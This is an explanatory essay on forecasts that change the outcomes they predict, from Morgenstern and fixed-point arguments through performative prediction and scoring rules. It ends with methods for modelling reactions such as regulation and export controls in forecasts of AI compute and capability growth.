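A fairer test would use forecasts recorded before the results were known, and Epoch AI's 2025 report could supply them. It projects annual growth until 2030 of four- to fivefold in the compute for the largest training runs, two- to threefold in the cost of training, 2.3-fold in the stock of leading AI chips and 2.1-fold in the power needed for the largest runs. Towns, state governments and utility customers can obstruct the power supply much more directly than anyone outside a few governments can obstruct the chip supply. If trend forecasts miss new opposition, the power forecast should turn out too high by more than the chip forecast does.

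## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Epoch AI's projections will be simple to score in 2030 only if publishing them did not affect the outcomes. If state officials tightened permits because of the power forecast, the forecast would have helped cause its own error. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a public forecast can be correct when the people it concerns can react to it.

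### Morgenstern's objection and the 1954 reply

In a 1928 book that he wrote while at Harvard, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Better statistics could not answer this objection. The Harvard Economic Service was then forecasting business conditions from a set of curves, and Morgenstern also thought the economy too complex for such regular patterns. The historian Walter Friedman describes the argument in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019).

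Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes, who tries to guess what Professor Moriarty will do while Moriarty tries to guess what Holmes has guessed. Each guess changes the other man's best move, and Morgenstern saw no end to this chain of guesses. He thought the problem was worse in an economy, which has far more than two players. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't change the weather.

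In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. They asked when a public prediction could still come true, using the price of a commodity as their example. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections. Published polls may move voters toward the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing one (an underdog effect).

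Both papers treat the outcome as a function of the published forecast:

y = R(p)

A published forecast p leads to an outcome y = R(p), where R describes how people respond. The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

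In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The line for R starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the line is drawn without lifting the pencil and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal.

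### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a disaster will happen, and the precautions people take after reading it lower the true risk to:

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the forecaster publishes 0, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 0.8. A forecaster who works this out in private and then publishes 0.8 will be wrong, because the reaction brings the risk down to 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. The forecast that holds is the one that equals its own result:

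p = 0.8 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.8

p = 0.5

Publishing 0.5 lowers the risk by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5.

A forecaster who cannot solve the equation can still reach the answer by repeatedly revising the forecast, each time publishing the risk that the previous forecast produced.

| Published forecast | True risk that results |
|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.320 |
| 0.320 | 0.608 |
| 0.608 | 0.435 |
| 0.435 | 0.539 |
| 0.539 | 0.477 |
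| 0.477 | 0.514 |

The forecasts alternate between too high and too low, but they converge on 0.5 because R(p) − 0.5 = −0.6 × (p − 0.5). Each forecast is 60% as far from 0.5 as the one before. The first is 0.3 away, and after seven revisions the forecast is within 0.01.

Revision fails if people react too strongly. If R(p) = 1 − p, the fixed point is still 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.8 will keep alternating between 0.2 and 0.8. Moving only halfway toward the latest result solves this, since halfway from 0.8 to 0.2 is 0.5. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, found the same pattern in a model of crowds in which some members, whom he calls hermits, do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding the busy road. The crowd swings back and forth forever if hermits fully correct their expectations after every mistake,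 but the swings die out if they correct them only partly.

Revision also requires the forecaster to learn the true risk after each forecast, which is impossible for a disaster that either happens once or does not. The alternative is to know R in advance, but Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters would then need to know how people act on their expectations and how far they will believe the forecast. If readers in the example were half as responsive, the risk would be 0.8 − 0.3p. Publishing 0.5 would then leave a risk of 0.65, and the correct forecast would be about 0.62. Even for elections, where polls and results are plentiful, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published work differs on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are.

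Later economists differed on how widely the 1954 result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy of linked markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in principle in most self-defeating cases. The two positions are compatible because "most" leaves room for Jordan's exceptions. Neither helps a forecaster who does not know R.

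### When every published probability is wrong

The proof breaks down if R can jump. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example based on Covid-19. Authorities order social distancing only if the published probability of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes:

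R(p) = 1 if p is 0.5 or less

R(p) = 0 if p is more than 0.5

If a forecaster publishes 0.9, people distance themselves and the true risk is 0, but if the forecast is 0.3 or exactly 0.5, they don't and the true risk is 1. No forecast from 0 to 1 matches the risk that results from publishing it. In Simon's drawing, the line showing the resulting risk runs along the top of the square, drops to the bottom at the halfway point and never touches the diagonal, where forecast and risk are equal.

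Thresholds like this are common. School counselors, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level. But forecasters often do not know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose the authorities have one, but the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that a forecast of p triggers distancing is then p, so the forecaster's own estimate of the outbreak risk is 1 − p. A forecast of 0.5 is therefore consistent, because the forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold smooths out the jump. The problem returns if the forecaster learns the threshold from experience.

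Forecasters can also avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid-19 project in Germany and Poland that made only short-term forecasts, over which its organizers expected new public health measures to make little difference. This works only when the forecast period is shorter than the reaction delay, so it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast for next year.

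### How conditions repair the forecast

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome under each of several circumstances. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster would publish a risk of 0 with distancing and 1 without it. The authorities choose distancing, the outbreak does not come, and the forecast is still correct, because publishing it changed their choice but not the risk under either option. Climate scientists do the same when they project temperatures for several emissions paths.

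Boeken and colleagues prove that the condition must be chosen so that the forecast can affect the outcome only through it. Once we know which condition came about, knowing what the forecaster published should tell us nothing more about the outcome. If the forecast can affect the outcome by any other route, people could react in a way that makes every possible conditional forecast wrong, and the forecaster can't rule this out without knowing more about them.

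A forecast of risk conditioned on whether the government orders distancing can still change its own outcome, because frightened readers may stay home without an order. The risk without an order then depends on how alarming the published number is, so the forecaster again has to find a fixed point, a number that stays correct after readers react to it, and there may not be one. A better condition would be how much contact people have with each other, because both the order and the fear change the risk by reducing contact.

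*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, uses bank lending as a more ordinary example. A bank predicts how likely each customer is to default and charges higher interest to those with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Predicting the risk separately for each interest rate could remove that effect. But customers may also change their payment habits to lower their predicted risk, and conditioning on the interest rate would not remove this second effect.

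A conditional forecast can mislead when the condition and the outcome share a hidden cause. If governments order distancing mainly when hospitals are already filling up, outbreaks will often follow orders, and the risk "if the government acts" will look high even though acting helps. Past orders may therefore not show an official what a new order would do.

Conditional forecasts have two further drawbacks. Once the authorities act, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't, so part of the forecast goes unchecked. And a reader who wants a single overall probability still has to estimate how likely each condition is, which may depend on the forecast. A condition that specifies as much as "if people halve their contacts" makes the forecast reliable partly by leaving out the hard question of whether they will.

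### Performative prediction and calibration

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought this problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. The name comes from philosophers of language, who call a sentence performative if saying it does something, as "I promise" does. When a company uses a model trained on past data, people respond to it, and the new data no longer resemble the old. Companies usually deal with this by retraining the model.

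The four researchers proved that retraining settles down if people do not respond too strongly. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by at most:

ε × β ÷ γ

The term ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β how sharply the model's error responds to shifts in the data, and γ how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1. In the disaster example, with squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.6, so each revision removed 40% of the remaining error.

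A stable model is a resting point, meaning that no alternative performs better on the data produced by the model's own use. It is not necessarily the best model available, since a different one might have changed people's behavior in a way that made them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore separate learning, which fits a model to current conditions, from steering, which changes those conditions to make prediction easier.

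The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first. In politics, the effects of earlier forecasts often persist. A law that an alarming forecast helped to pass may stay in force after the forecaster lowers the estimate.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question without assuming that R is continuous. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can make calibrated forecasts however people respond, provided that the outcome stays within fixed limits and the forecaster may choose among forecasts at random. The method is practical because the forecaster learns from repeated rounds and needs about as much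 data as ordinary prediction does.

In the threshold example, the forecaster can do better by choosing at random between 0.5 and 0.501, with equal probability. The authorities act only on 0.501, so the outbreak comes half the time, which is almost exactly the average forecast. The record looks excellent when the forecasts are rounded to two decimal places, but the third decimal shows that an outbreak followed every 0.500 and no 0.501. In cases like this, Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. It is also of little use to someone forecasting a single national event.

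Even a well-calibrated forecast may be a bad one to publish. In Perdomo's main example, the true probability always lands very close to the published one:

R(p) = p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less

R(p) = p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5

The calibrated forecaster publishes numbers at or just above 0.5, which makes the event about 50% likely. The average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest any forecast can produce here. Publishing 0 makes the event 1% likely and cuts the average squared error to 0.01. If the event is a disaster, publishing 0 is also much safer than publishing 1, which makes the disaster 99% likely. But both forecasts give the same error, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the safer one.

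### Forecasters who profit from steering

Scoring rules are formulas that reward forecasters for accuracy. A rule is proper if honest forecasters can expect to do at least as well as dishonest ones. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is:

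(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

Forecasters without influence can change only the first term, which is smallest when they report p. Influential forecasters can also shrink the second term by making the outcome more certain.

Alan Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calculated how much this distorts forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a published forecast pulls the true probability one-fifth of the way toward itself. Forecasters who honestly report 0.70 expect a penalty of 0.210. Reporting about 0.77 instead raises the true probability to 0.713 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.207. The gain is small because the influence is weak. If the forecast pulled the probability more than halfway, the best report would be 0 or 1.

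Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed fee and penalizing them if an audit finds that they misreported. Audits also help when the fee depends on accuracy. If the expected penalty equals the squared distance from the honest figure, the best report in the example falls from 0.77 to 0.725. But auditors need some idea of what an honest forecast would have been, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible.

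Forecasters can still be tempted to misreport when their forecasts are conditional, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example that fits an agency choosing between two programs. One program has a 50% chance of working and the other 25%, and the agency will pick whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the agency picks the better program, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports 20% for the better program and 25% for the worse. The agency then picks the worse program, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the agency doesn't run the better program.

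Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even when the condition captures every route of influence. They offer two partial repairs:

- The agency can pay the forecaster mainly according to whether the chosen program works, and add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the programs, or steering pays again.
- The agency can estimate how unpredictable the chosen program was and subtract that from the penalty. Forecasters then gain nothing from steering toward an easy case, but a false report about the rejected program still costs them nothing. The method also requires several trials of each program in use, so it suits hospitals or schools better than one-time decisions.

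### Warnings and self-fulfilling forecasts

The disaster example illustrates the distinction between warnings and predictions that Stefan Schubert drew in explaining sleepwalk bias. The warning of 0.8 and the prediction of 0.5 are both correct, because the warning assumes that nobody responds and the prediction allows for people's responses.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post, applies this distinction to climate change, pandemics and AI. According to the post, climate scientists often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers because they fear that if their forecasts allowed for countermeasures, people would worry less and be less likely to take them. That is plausible, but the post gives no evidence about scientists' motives, and journalists may prefer the more dramatic quotation.

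Someone who cares only about preventing a disaster has a reason to exaggerate. In the disaster example, publishing a forecast of 1 lowers the risk to 0.2, while an honest forecast leaves it at 0.5. But exaggeration can damage the forecaster's credibility. If readers discover it and become half as responsive, a forecast of 1 leaves the risk at 0.5, and an honest forecast leaves it at about 0.62.

According to the post, predictions of AI catastrophe are likely to influence companies, regulators and philanthropists, and unstated conditions may explain some of the wide disagreement among forecasters. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% under weak regulation and 5% under strict regulation. One thinks strict regulation is 80% likely and reports an overall risk of 8%. The other thinks it is 20% likely and reports 17%. The 9-point gap comes entirely from their different forecasts of regulation,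 though it looks like a disagreement about AI.

A reader of the post pointed out, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had in 1954, that if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, there is normally a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. A self-defeating forecast therefore need not be a paradox. Conditional forecasts are still useful, because a company or legislature deciding what to do needs to know the risk under each choice, and a consistent forecast gives only the overall risk after everyone has responded.

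Other forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict. If a streaming service predicts that viewers will like a video and displays it prominently, more people will watch it. Palacio-Vera gives the example of a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. He uses the term "trackers" for people who copy what they expect the crowd to do.

A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one correct value. Suppose a bank fails if the published probability of failure is above one half, and survives otherwise. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would each be correct. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public prediction is possible even when nobody could have predicted the outcome in private. When people only partly believe the forecast, the reverse can happen. In one of his examples, a forecaster publicly predicts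 that seven-eighths of a group will cooperate but privately predicts seven-sixteenths, knowing that the true share will be half the published figure. Only the private prediction comes true.

These effects make it hard to test a theory by its forecasts. People may act on a prediction and make a false theory look right, or act to prevent the predicted outcome and make a sound theory look wrong. RAND's reviewers noted that an optimistic AI forecast can both attract investment and prompt regulation. Similarly, a forecast that a rival country is about to take the lead could prompt a government to start its own program, but the rival might then speed up too.

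Opposite reactions to a forecast can also cancel out, which makes them hard to detect. Suppose that for every ten points a forecaster adds to the published chance of some AI milestone, new investment raises the true chance by three points and new regulation lowers it by three. A researcher comparing forecasts with outcomes would conclude that publication had no effect. Investors can react within days, while a law may take a year or more, so the same forecast could speed AI up at first and slow it down later.

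## Ways to build reactions into a forecast

A forecaster who expects a reaction can use four methods to put numbers on it: an equation in which growth provokes its own opposition, a yearly probability that a government will suddenly change the rules, a tree of scenarios in which each side responds to the other, and forecasters' answers to questions about what will happen if someone takes a particular step. These methods need different inputs and fail in different ways, and a forecaster can combine them.

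### A feedback equation

The model in this section is illustrative. Nobody has fitted it to AI data, and its numbers are examples rather than estimates. It tracks two quantities, the stock x of something that is growing, such as AI chips, and the strength of opposition R:

yearly change in ln x = g − bR

yearly change in R = a × (whatever provokes the opposition) − dR

Here g is the growth rate without new opposition, b is how much each unit of opposition slows growth, a is how fast opposition builds, and d is how fast it fades. If d is 0.5 and no new opposition forms, opposition falls by about 39% in a year.

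The result depends heavily on what provokes people. Suppose they react to speed, as a county might when five data center proposals arrive in one year. Opposition levels off when it builds as fast as it fades, which happens at R = (a/d) × growth. Putting that into the first equation gives the rate at which growth settles:

settled growth = g ÷ (1 + ab/d)

Epoch AI projected 2.3-fold yearly growth for AI chips, which makes g 0.833. If ab/d is 0.25, settled growth is 0.833 ÷ 1.25 = 0.666, or about 1.95-fold a year. If this slower rate applies from the third year, the stock grows about 20-fold in four years (2.3 × 2.3 × 1.95 × 1.95) instead of 28-fold, and it reaches the 28-fold level six months late. That delay is ab/d times the two years between the start of the slowdown and the originally forecast date, so it keeps lengthening for as long as the opposition lasts.

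People might instead react to size, for example if the total land and power that data centers use bothers them. If size is measured by the rise in ln x since the opposition began, opposition builds as long as the stock grows, and growth eventually stops when ln x has risen by g ÷ (ab/d). With the same numbers, that rise is 3.33, a 28-fold increase in x.

The table compares the two versions, with d at 0.5, ab at 0.125 and opposition building from zero at the start.

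| Years | No new opposition | Reaction to speed | Reaction to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2 | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 4 | 28-fold | 18-fold | 14-fold |
| 6 | 148-fold | 71-fold | 27-fold |
| 9 | 1,800-fold | 520-fold | 35-fold |

After one year nobody could tell the three columns apart. After nine, one is about 50 times another.

The stock in the last column passes its ceiling of 28-fold because opposition lags behind it. The stock reaches 28-fold a little after year six, while still growing by 19% a year, and peaks at 35-fold in the tenth year. By then opposition is strong enough to shrink the stock, which drifts back toward 28-fold. This version would be a poor model of algorithmic progress, because a stock of published methods can't shrink the way a stock of chips can when owners don't replace the ones that wear out.

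Delay can also produce cycles when people react to speed. Suppose this period's growth depends on how fast the stock was growing two years earlier, and ab/d is still 0.25. Yearly growth falls from 2.3-fold to 1.87-fold, rebounds to 1.97-fold and then settles near 1.95-fold. If ab/d is 1, growth never settles. It stops, which leaves opponents with nothing to oppose, and two years later it is back at 2.3-fold. Above 1, the swings widen until the equation stops making sense.

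A forecaster can model reactions that speed up a trend by making b negative in the same equation. If fast growth attracts investors and ab/d is −0.25, yearly growth rises from 2.3-fold to about 3.0-fold.

The equation's main weakness is that the data rarely determine its parameters. If nobody can measure R directly, a forecaster can estimate only the product ab, not a and b separately. Steady growth of 1.95-fold a year looks the same whether opposition is slowing a faster trend or there is no opposition. To distinguish these cases, a forecaster needs to see growth change while opposition is also changing.

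One year of change may also be too little to estimate ab/d. Losing all the 2028 data center capacity that UBS considered at risk would cut growth in yearly American additions from about 64% to 15%. If growth stayed at 15%, ab/d would be about 2.5, ten times the value used above and well into the range where delay produces growing swings. But developers could build the delayed campuses in 2029, in which case growth would rebound and the true value would be much lower.

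### From slower compute to slower capability

Fewer chips matter to most readers only if they mean weaker models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert one into the other, using METR's time horizon:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

"Compute" here means all the computing power a laboratory uses for research and development, including experiments and training. If growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

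The formula follows if the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and if better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. Ideas may also get harder to find over time. Under these conditions, the growth rate of algorithmic quality settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, so when compute growth slows, both training compute and algorithmic quality grow more slowly.

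Whitfill and colleagues tested one link in this chain, the effect of training compute on time horizon, in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in size and compute. On a log-log chart, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, and a single slope for all the models explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for uneven training data. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the top, which suggests diminishing returns. The evidence is thin because the study covered only two families and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

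They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. With diminishing returns, the one-week milestone would be delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

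The 2029 figure is outdated because it assumed the old seven-month doubling time. A working month of about 167 hours is 2.6 doublings beyond the best public models of November 2026, so models would reach that length around September 2027 at the faster pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured.

The acceleration also casts doubt on the formula, because its derivation requires compute and time horizons to have grown at constant rates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. If time horizons can speed up without a matching jump in compute, the ratio in the formula is not fixed and may not hold in a slowdown.

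Anthropic's chief science officer has challenged the central role of compute more directly, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a third of what xAI used for Grok 3 in early 2025. Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the gain. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

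Pretraining has also had a break in trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

None of this refutes Whitfill and colleagues outright, because they never claimed that algorithms were unimportant. They claimed that better algorithms depend on compute. A company can use modest amounts for its final training runs and enormous amounts for the experiments that make those runs efficient, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar point about METR's finding that AI itself caused 80% of the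 recent speedup at Anthropic. Faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for them, and once he counts that compute separately, AI's share drops below half. In the model he uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose, as in the feedback example, that a laboratory has 20 times its starting compute after four years instead of 28 times. With the same research labor, its software progress would be about 14% slower. If AI agents did most of the research, the slowdown could approach 28%, because the agents would need chips too.

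Some algorithms help more at larger scale. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) suggests that mixture-of-experts designs might save 10% on a small training run but make a very large one four times as efficient. Laboratories limited to smaller runs would miss part of such gains, although Davidson thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure progress.

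Forecasters can turn the disagreement into a range. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold. On a log scale, compute growth therefore accounts for a little under half of total progress. The feedback example cuts compute growth by a fifth for two years. That would put capability about two and a half months behind the trend if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute at all, and six months behind under the proportionality formula. A forecaster without inside knowledge of a laboratory's experiments has little basis for choosing a point within that range.

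### A yearly chance of a policy shock

The feedback equation suits opposition that builds gradually, but governments often change rules on a single day. For those changes a forecaster can estimate three inputs: the probability h that a shock happens in a given year, how much it slows growth, and how long it lasts. The chance of getting through T years without one is:

(1 − h)^T

Suppose that at the start of each year there is a 10% chance of a shock that would cut chip growth from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year for the rest of a four-year period. The original trend then has a 66% chance of lasting all four years.

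| When the shock comes | Probability | Growth after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 28-fold |
| Start of year 4 | 7% | 18-fold |
| Start of year 3 | 8% | 12-fold |
| Start of year 2 | 9% | 8-fold |
| Start of year 1 | 10% | 5-fold |

The average is about 22-fold, which matches no row. The plain forecast of 28-fold is still by far the most likely outcome. The method adds a one-in-four chance of ending at 12-fold or below, which should matter more than the average to a company deciding whether to build a chip factory.

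A simple way to estimate h is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, its chance next year is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule gives different answers depending on what counts as the event. The American advice that renting out computing power was not an export had stood for 17 full years by early 2026, so the rule puts the chance of a change that year at 1 ÷ 19, or about 5%. But Washington changed some part of its chip controls on China every year from 2022 to 2026, and counting any such change gives 6 ÷ 7, or 86%, for the next year. A forecaster in January 2026 would have had to decide which history applied to cloud rental. The better estimate was probably in between, because officials who revise the controls every year are likely to reach a well-known loophole eventually.

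The forecasting rule also treats every year alike, while risks rise and fall with elections, draft laws and scandals. The scandal over Jensen Huang helped bring on the November rule, and nobody could have predicted it from a base rate.

Shocks also come in clusters. On November 23, days after the rental rule took effect, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that Huang was back at Nvidia by early December and that more legislation was on the way, and they expect no return to the old arrangements. The rental rule outlasted the event that prompted it, but a freeze on data center permits in Texas ended after about eight weeks. Forecasters will overstate the damage if they assume that every shock is permanent, and they will understate the chance of several at once if they treat shocks as independent.

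### Branching scenarios

A scenario tree includes the other side's responses, which a single probability of a policy shock leaves out. The forecaster lists the decisions that matter, considers how the other side would respond to each, estimates the outcome at the end of every branch and, ideally, assigns probabilities.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, works through such a tree for chips. It measures the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms in any country. Under a "transactional" policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it would block remote access and smuggling and withdraw permission to sell the H200. Under each policy, China's own chip output grows either weakly or strongly.

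The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 under the transactional policy. Under strict enforcement, it doubles that year from 6 to 12. By 2030 the branches are further apart. The last column converts each ratio into a rough lag, using the formula applied earlier to China's chip shortage, which assumes effective compute grows about 12.7-fold a year.

| US policy | China's chip output | Ratio in 2030 | Rough lag |
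|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows weakly | 5 to 1 | 8 months |
| Transactional | Grows strongly | 3 to 1 | 5 months |
| Strict enforcement | Grows weakly | 17 to 1 | 13 months |
| Strict enforcement | Grows strongly | 5 to 1 | 8 months |

Under strict enforcement, China's response matters as much as the American decision. A forecaster who knew that Washington would enforce the controls would still face a range from 5 to 17 for the 2030 ratio. Someone who saw a ratio of 5 that year could not tell from that alone which policy had produced it.

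The tree can also be used to test the argument, made by Huang and others, that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance, so that strict enforcement makes strong growth in Chinese chips more likely. If strict enforcement made strong growth certain, the ratio in 2030 would be 5, the same as the highest the transactional policy can produce. On Rhodium Group's numbers, backfire could therefore cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030 but could not reverse it. A reversal might come later, since a Chinese chip industry that had grown strongly would keep growing after the forecast ends. The ratio also leaves out lost sales and Chinese retaliation, which could reduce the benefit further.

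Rhodium Group gives no probabilities in its main findings and thinks the most likely course is a muddle between the two policies. Readers may treat the four branches as equally likely anyway, or remember only the most striking one. Trees also grow quickly. Three decisions with three options each make 27 branches, and few analysts can carefully estimate that many outcomes.

The strict branches depend on closing leaks that are hard to measure. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Ordinary servers explain some of the gap, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per machine on shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia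 suggests AI hardware. They also note that Chinese companies may legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad. If that route stayed open, enforcement would be looser than the strict branches assume.

### Conditional questions for forecasters

When no formula fits, a forecast can rely on people's judgment. Sarma and colleagues recommend building AI forecasts around conditional questions. They argue that decision-makers have historically neglected forecasts partly because a probability alone does not show how their own choices would change it. This method requires a panel of forecasters and a condition precise enough for a stranger to judge whether it was met.

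For data centers, an organizer might ask three things:

- How likely is Texas to stop issuing environmental permits for large data centers for at least 90 days in 2027?
- If it does, how many gigawatts will American developers add in 2028?
- If it does not, how many will they add?

Suppose the panel puts the chance of a pause at 60% and expects 50 gigawatts with a pause and 62 without one. The combined forecast is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 62, or about 55 gigawatts. The organizer should also ask for the 2028 total directly, without mentioning Texas. If the same panel then answers 62, its members have been extending the trend and leaving out a pause they consider likely. This one extra question tests for the omission that critics of trend forecasts complain about.

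The 12-gigawatt difference is not necessarily the effect of the pause, because if Texas stops issuing permits, opposition there is probably strong in other ways too. The forecasts are also slow to score, since only one of the two conditional questions will ever have an answer. Asking the same questions about a dozen states would produce more results, and asking about early signs, such as the number of permits issued by June, would produce them sooner.

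Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. At the current doubling rate, the time horizon at 50% reliability would grow from 27 hours to 80 hours, or two work weeks, in under six months, about May 2027. A forecaster who wants a panel's view of how governments would respond would therefore need to ask soon.

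### Where delays and sizes can be estimated

The timing of a reaction is usually easier to estimate than its size, because many delays come from known procedures. A legislature has a closing date, a moratorium has an expiry date, and a data center takes 12 to 18 months to build. Local moratoria provide the most data, with more than 300 on record. A researcher could measure how long after the first proposal each one began, how long it lasted and how much planned capacity it held up. The data on export controls consist of only a handful of changes by one government, so any estimate of their typical effect will rely on judgment.

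Epidemiologists have worked on this problem with far better data. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither governments nor individuals changed their behavior, a scenario they called unlikely. They also modeled a government that imposed restrictions when weekly admissions to intensive care passed a threshold and lifted them when admissions fell. In this model, restrictions were in force about two-thirds of the time, and the epidemic became a series of waves, the kind of cycle that a delayed reaction produces.

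Joshua Weitz and colleagues, writing in *PNAS* in 2020, built the public's caution into the equations for the disease itself:

transmission = normal transmission ÷ (1 + (deaths ÷ critical level)^k)

The critical level is the daily number of deaths at which people's caution halves transmission, and k measures how sharply they respond. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others and k is 1. While few people are immune, deaths settle at 1.5 times the critical level, because at that point caution reduces the number each infected person infects to one. The model produces plateaus instead of a single sharp peak, and it can also produce oscillations because deaths follow infections by weeks. A model without the reaction would predict a much higher peak.

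Climate researchers face the same difficulty over a longer period. In a 2022 *Nature* paper, Frances Moore and colleagues modeled public opinion, policy and the cost of clean technology as parts of one system, in which each affects the others, rather than taking an emissions path as given. They simulated 100,000 futures, which fell into five groups with warming in 2100 between 1.8 and 3.6 degrees Celsius. The responsiveness of political institutions was one of the factors that mattered most.

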